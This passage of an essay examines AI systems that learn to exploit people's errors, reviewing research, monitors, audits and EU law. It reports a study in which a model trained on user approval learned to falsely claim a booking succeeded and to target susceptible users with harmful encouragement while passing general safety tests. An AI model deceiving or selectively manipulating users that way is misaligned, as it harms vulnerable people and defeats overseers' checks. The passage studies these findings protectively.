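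To separate wording from content, Cheng and colleagues gave several language models the same facts to present. Another language model then read each text and chose an answer, once imitating a rational reader and once a biased one. With text by GPT-5.1, the simulated rational reader was right 92.3 percent of the time and the biased one 91.9 percent. With text by a small Llama model, the figures were 80.1 and 74.0 percent. Wording therefore made little difference to the simulated readers when the text came from larger models. The test involved no real people, so it remains uncertain how much of the harm to the 162 participants came from wording.

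### Learning whom to target

Steering can also emerge from training meant only to please users. In 2024, many developers were interested in training language models on free user feedback, such as thumbs up and thumbs down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this might teach a model. They used simulated users and Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

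In one setting, users asked a language model to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second language model to filter such lies out of the training data, the first model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most approved of honest advice, but a few approved of encouragement. Even when only 2 percent were susceptible to encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else good advice.

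A calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 90 percent of susceptible users and 30 percent of the rest approve of encouragement, and these percentages are reversed for honest advice.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval if 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 31.2% |
| Advises everyone honestly | 88.8% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90.0% |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower approval, but encouraging only the susceptible ones raises it slightly, so training pushes the model to distinguish them from other users. A company that tracked only average approval would see it rise by about one point.

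This chatbot learned an implicit model of human weakness without being given one, because recognising susceptible users earned it more approval. The descriptions of these users often hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to find, but the chatbot also learned to target them in a version without such hints.

Williams and colleagues found similar effects with Google's Gemma 2 models. They didn't test real users, whose weaknesses may be harder to recognise, and the models are now old. They also ran public tests for flattery and toxic language on the model trained with a group of users in which 2 percent were susceptible. It scored about the same as before training, probably because general tests rarely contain the cues that trigger this targeted behaviour.

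## What keeps a model of human limits working for the person modelled?

In Alon and colleagues' simulation, the receiver protected itself by refusing to deal with suspicious senders. A customer of a large shopping site can't protect herself that way, so she depends on other protection, which could come from rival advisers, warning software, auditors or the law. Each has to work against an operator that earns more when its users make mistakes.

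### Consulting several biased advisers

Someone who trusts no single AI adviser can consult several and hope that their biases cancel out. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this serves her almost as well as an adviser that wants exactly what she wants. Their main condition, market alignment, is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to her own. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to her of action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be its value to adviser *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and summing to 1, and a constant *c* such that

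|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every *a* and *y*.

The number ε is the alignment error. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who consults medical AIs that favour particular drug companies. The table uses invented numbers for such a case, in which each AI weighs the patient's interests but adds 0.20 for its sponsor's drug.

| Treatment | Value to the patient | Adviser sponsored by X | Adviser sponsored by Y | Average of the advisers |
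|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Drug Y | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the two drugs are the only options, the advisers' average is 0.10 above the patient's value for each. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which is better, so the biases cancel and ε is 0. But no company sells rest, so both advisers are biased against it. No choice of weights removes a bias that all the advisers share, so when rest is also an option, the smallest possible ε is 0.05.

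Suppose the doctor doesn't know that rest is better and prescribes each drug half the time. Each adviser then gets 0.62 on average, but would get only 0.60 if it told the doctor the truth, so both stay silent and the patient loses 0.08. If rest were more than 0.10 better than the drugs, both advisers would prefer to tell the truth. Competition therefore limits the harm from a shared bias to about the size of that bias, but doesn't remove it.

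### Why predictable noise can protect the user

One of Collina and colleagues' results applies to a user who makes errors. In each round of conversation, she honestly tells every adviser how good she currently thinks each option is. She then chooses by the logit rule with precision λ. The advisers know this, and their strategies for talking to her form a Nash equilibrium. The result also assumes that her information and theirs overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful.

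If values run from 0 to 1 and there are *n* options, their Theorem 5 guarantees her an average result of at least

OPT − 2ε − *E* − (log *n*)/λ.

OPT is what she would get if she knew everything that she and the advisers know between them, and always chose the best option. The last term is the most she can lose through her own noise. *E* covers what the conversation fails to convey after *K* rounds:

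*E* = 2(10ζ^(1/3) + δ) + exp(40λζ^(1/3)) − 1 + δ, with ζ = √(3*n*/(*K*δ)).

Here ζ is how closely she and an adviser come to agree, and δ is the chance that they don't agree that closely.

Raising the precision λ shrinks the last term but increases *E*, because a tiny change in belief can reverse the decision of someone who never errs. Suppose she values option A at 0.50 and option B at 0.51, and an adviser raises her estimate of A by 0.02. If she chooses perfectly, she switches from always picking B to always picking A. With a precision of 10, her chance of picking A rises only from 47.5 to 52.5 percent.

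The proof needs this steadiness because it compares the equilibrium with what would happen if any one adviser became fully honest. Since small differences in what she learns hardly change her choices, the outcome is about the same whichever adviser becomes honest. No adviser gains by switching to honesty in equilibrium, so each likes the equilibrium at least about as well as the honest outcome. A weighted average of the advisers' goals is close to her own goal, so she can't be much worse off in equilibrium than with an honest adviser.

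The guarantee is too weak to support many conclusions about real conversations. With two options and no alignment error, the formula requires more than 10²⁴ rounds to keep the total loss below 0.2, whatever the precision. Real conversations might do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

In another of Collina and colleagues' results, which is closer to how people buy software, the user tries every adviser and then deals only with the one that serves her best. In equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, and this result needs no assumption about overlapping information. If she were doing worse than that, any adviser could get her to choose it by behaving as a perfectly aligned one would, and at least one would prefer that outcome.

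### When the advisers share a bias

Both results depend on market alignment. Collina and colleagues tested this condition by having a language model rate films under 100 differently worded instructions. The best weighted average of these ratings predicted people's average ratings with 71 percent less squared error than the ratings from the best single instruction, but a simple average did worse than that instruction. The instructions differed in wording and none involved selling a product, so the test provides little evidence about companies that share a commercial interest.

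Market alignment is also likely if every adviser's goal matches the user's on average and the advisers' errors are independent. With five options and ten possible states of the world, 381 such advisers would give a 95 percent chance of an alignment error of at most 0.1. But developers who train on similar feedback will produce advisers with similar errors. If most raters overlook confident falsehoods, every adviser trained on their ratings may learn to state falsehoods confidently, and consulting more advisers won't help.

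Collina and colleagues also assume that the user draws correct conclusions from what she hears, so her only error is noise in her final choice. The ticket shopper errs because she doesn't know about seller A's late fee. Seller B's assistant would gain by telling her. If B hid a fee too, neither seller's assistant would have a reason to mention fees, and the shopper would need an adviser that earned nothing from either sale.

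### Warning people during a conversation

Such an adviser could watch the conversation and warn her. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that sits beside a chatbot and barks when a separate language model detects a manipulative message. The model looks for five kinds of manipulation: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user didn't raise, and making harmful suggestions.

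In one study, 150 people in the United States planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot. In ten of its 28 messages, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the person. After each of these, the person could accept or reject what the chatbot was promoting. People could also flag any message they found manipulative.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group had no protection. Two read a briefing about manipulation beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two received warnings from the dog. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings at once, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

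| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Promoted choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

One kind of warning helped people resist manipulation without clearly helping them recognise it. Four in five people flagged none of the ten messages. The differences between groups in flagging, and in how much manipulation people later said they had noticed, could be due to chance. But people whose warnings were easy to dismiss were the only group to accept significantly fewer of the promoted choices than people with no protection.

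The results for different kinds of manipulation showed the same gap between noticing manipulation and resisting it. People flagged claims of human experience most often, at 14 percent, but still accepted 73 percent of the suggestions that came with them. In an earlier experiment cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

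Making people reply brought no clear benefit. It may have weakened the warning, perhaps by distracting them, but the difference between the two warning groups wasn't statistically significant.

Accepting fewer suggestions also isn't always an improvement, because a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be good. The best evidence of a benefit comes from a choice between two real hotels, in which the chatbot promoted the one with the higher price and lower rating. Half of the people without protection chose it, compared with 13 percent of those who could dismiss the warnings. Nobody paid for a room, though, and people spending their own money might have checked the prices even without warnings.

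The dog also gave false alarms. In the group that could dismiss warnings, it barked at about four of the 18 messages that weren't meant to manipulate anyone, and missed about one of the ten that were. The main measure counted only choices that followed manipulation, so it can't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice.

An operator that profits from errors won't install such a monitor, so somebody else has to. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a browser extension that runs on the user's own computer, although their prototype sent conversations to a model hosted by the researchers. They warn that such a monitor also steers people and could identify who is easiest to manipulate. In their data, people who trusted AI more accepted more of the promoted choices and reported noticing less manipulation. A company that ran both a shop and the monitor could use the monitor to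 find customers for the shop. A monitor that reads only the chat would also miss a fee on the payment page.

### Auditing records of behaviour

An auditor could instead look for the effects of steering in records of what people did. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to do this for systems that control when people receive rewards. They studied two tasks similar to the reward and attention tasks used by Dezfouli and colleagues.

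Researchers fitted small neural networks to people's choices. Each network has only four internal units, so researchers can see what drives its predictions. For example, they can find the fixed point, which is where a person's preference would settle if the same option kept giving no reward. In ordinary play with two options, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option was −0.24 in log odds, and under a system trained to steer people it was +1.11. In terms of probability, the chance of choosing a particular option rose from 44 to 75 percent. The fixed points for rewarded choices didn't change significantly.

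The proposed audit fits such a network to each user's records, calculates the fixed point, and flags anyone whose value has drifted outside the normal range. The audit relies on behaviour, so the auditor needn't read the operator's code or prove what the operator intended.

But the audit requires a model of each user's weaknesses. George and colleagues report that a person's fixed points before any steering predict how susceptible that person will be to it, with a correlation of −0.60. They present this as a way to identify people at risk before anyone manipulates them. An operator already has the records and could use the same list to choose its targets.

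A customer's records can also drift without any manipulation, for example if she starts favouring a shop because its prices fell. If a site steered people from their first visit, an auditor would have no earlier records to compare with. Outside the laboratory, the auditor may also not know which rewards a person noticed.

Some of these problems would disappear if auditors examined the system instead of its users. A regulator could require a shop to show a plain page to a random 1 percent of its customers, then compare what they pay with what the rest pay. If the plain-page group pays an average of $58 for the same ticket and the rest pay $63, the $5 difference measures the effect of the shop's usual design. This comparison uses the same baseline as our definition of exploitation, and nobody has to predict how susceptible each customer is. The auditor would still have to compare groups such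 as older and younger customers, because an average can hide severe harm to a few.

### The European bans

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans two relevant practices: manipulation, under Article 5(1)(a), and the exploitation of vulnerable people, under Article 5(1)(b). Both bans cover selling an AI system, putting it into service or using it. Each ban applies only if every condition in its column of the table is met.

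| Condition | Manipulation | Vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to decide in an informed way, leading to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Materially distorts it |
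| Harm | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely |
| Aim | Distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect | Distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect |

The hidden ticket fee probably falls outside both bans. It may well deceive the shopper, but $7 is hardly significant harm to one person. The Act's introductory text recognises harm that accumulates over time, which might matter if she buys tickets every week. The second ban covers only listed vulnerabilities, which don't include ordinary limits on reasoning, so it doesn't protect a healthy, well-paid adult who overlooks late fees or thinks only one step ahead.

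The EU AI Act's manipulation ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so a company can break it without intending to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise interprets the ban this way. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers systems that learn a deceptive technique by themselves. The European Commission has published guidelines on such questions, but the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that they are non-binding and that authorities must assess each case individually.

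The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them began to apply only on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that member states were still choosing the authorities responsible. Violations can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

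Several organisations and individuals asked the Commission to consider AI systems that enable manipulative design. The Commission replied that the existing bans cover the most harmful cases, and that laws on unfair commercial practices and digital services may cover others. It based this on the wording of the laws, since there was almost no experience of enforcing the bans.

### Developers' own rules

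Some AI developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to exploit psychological weaknesses to influence people. It also bars businesses using Claude from directing it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example with false urgency. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and count psychological manipulation and selective emphasis as steering.

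Anthropic's rule directly covers operators that profit from people's errors. OpenAI's rule, as worded, covers only the model's own agenda, so other rules have to cover a shop that earns commission on one product. Neither developer can stop an operator from using someone else's model. Models also don't always follow such rules. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, a model told not to deceive anyone still sometimes used manipulative techniques.

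### Exploitation that nobody ordered

A system can also learn to exploit people without anyone telling it to, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations did. The table compares how three kinds of rule apply to such cases, to deliberate exploitation, and to an assistant that helps people.

| Case | Rule against intending to exploit | Rule against causing harm | Rule against keeping individual profiles |
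|---|---|---|---|
| A shop orders its AI to hide fees from customers it has identified as careless | Applies | Applies if someone measures the harm | Applies |
| A system learns that showing fees late to everyone pays | Doesn't apply until the shop finds out and carries on | Applies if someone measures the harm | Doesn't apply |
| A chatbot learns to recognise susceptible users from what they write | Doesn't apply until the developer finds out and carries on | Applies if someone examines those users separately | Doesn't apply |
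| A buyer's assistant remembers that she misses late fees and warns her | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies, and stops the help |

A rule based only on intent gives companies a reason not to investigate what their systems have learned. A rule against profiles doesn't cover systems that work out a weakness during a single conversation, or that use one that nearly everyone shares, as Dezfouli and colleagues' system did in the attention task.

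Limits on profiles can still help if they restrict how sellers use the profiles. A shop that must offer everyone the same terms can't single out careless customers, while the buyer's assistant could still keep a record that its user overlooks late fees. A rule that sellers must show the full price first is even easier to check, but it works only against a trick regulators already know about.

A rule against harm comes closest to covering exploitation that a system has learned, provided someone has a duty to look for it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains a model for such a duty. It added bans, which apply from December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans cover both systems designed for this purpose and systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible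 outcome" and whose providers lack adequate safeguards.

The same test could apply to exploitation. Before releasing a chatbot trained on user approval, a developer would have to check whether it treats susceptible users worse than others, and correct it if it does. Williams and colleagues' experiments make such treatment foreseeable. General safety tests wouldn't be enough to detect it, since the chatbot in those experiments passed them. The developer could try to reproduce it with simulated users, but they would need realistic weaknesses, which requires an accurate model of human error.
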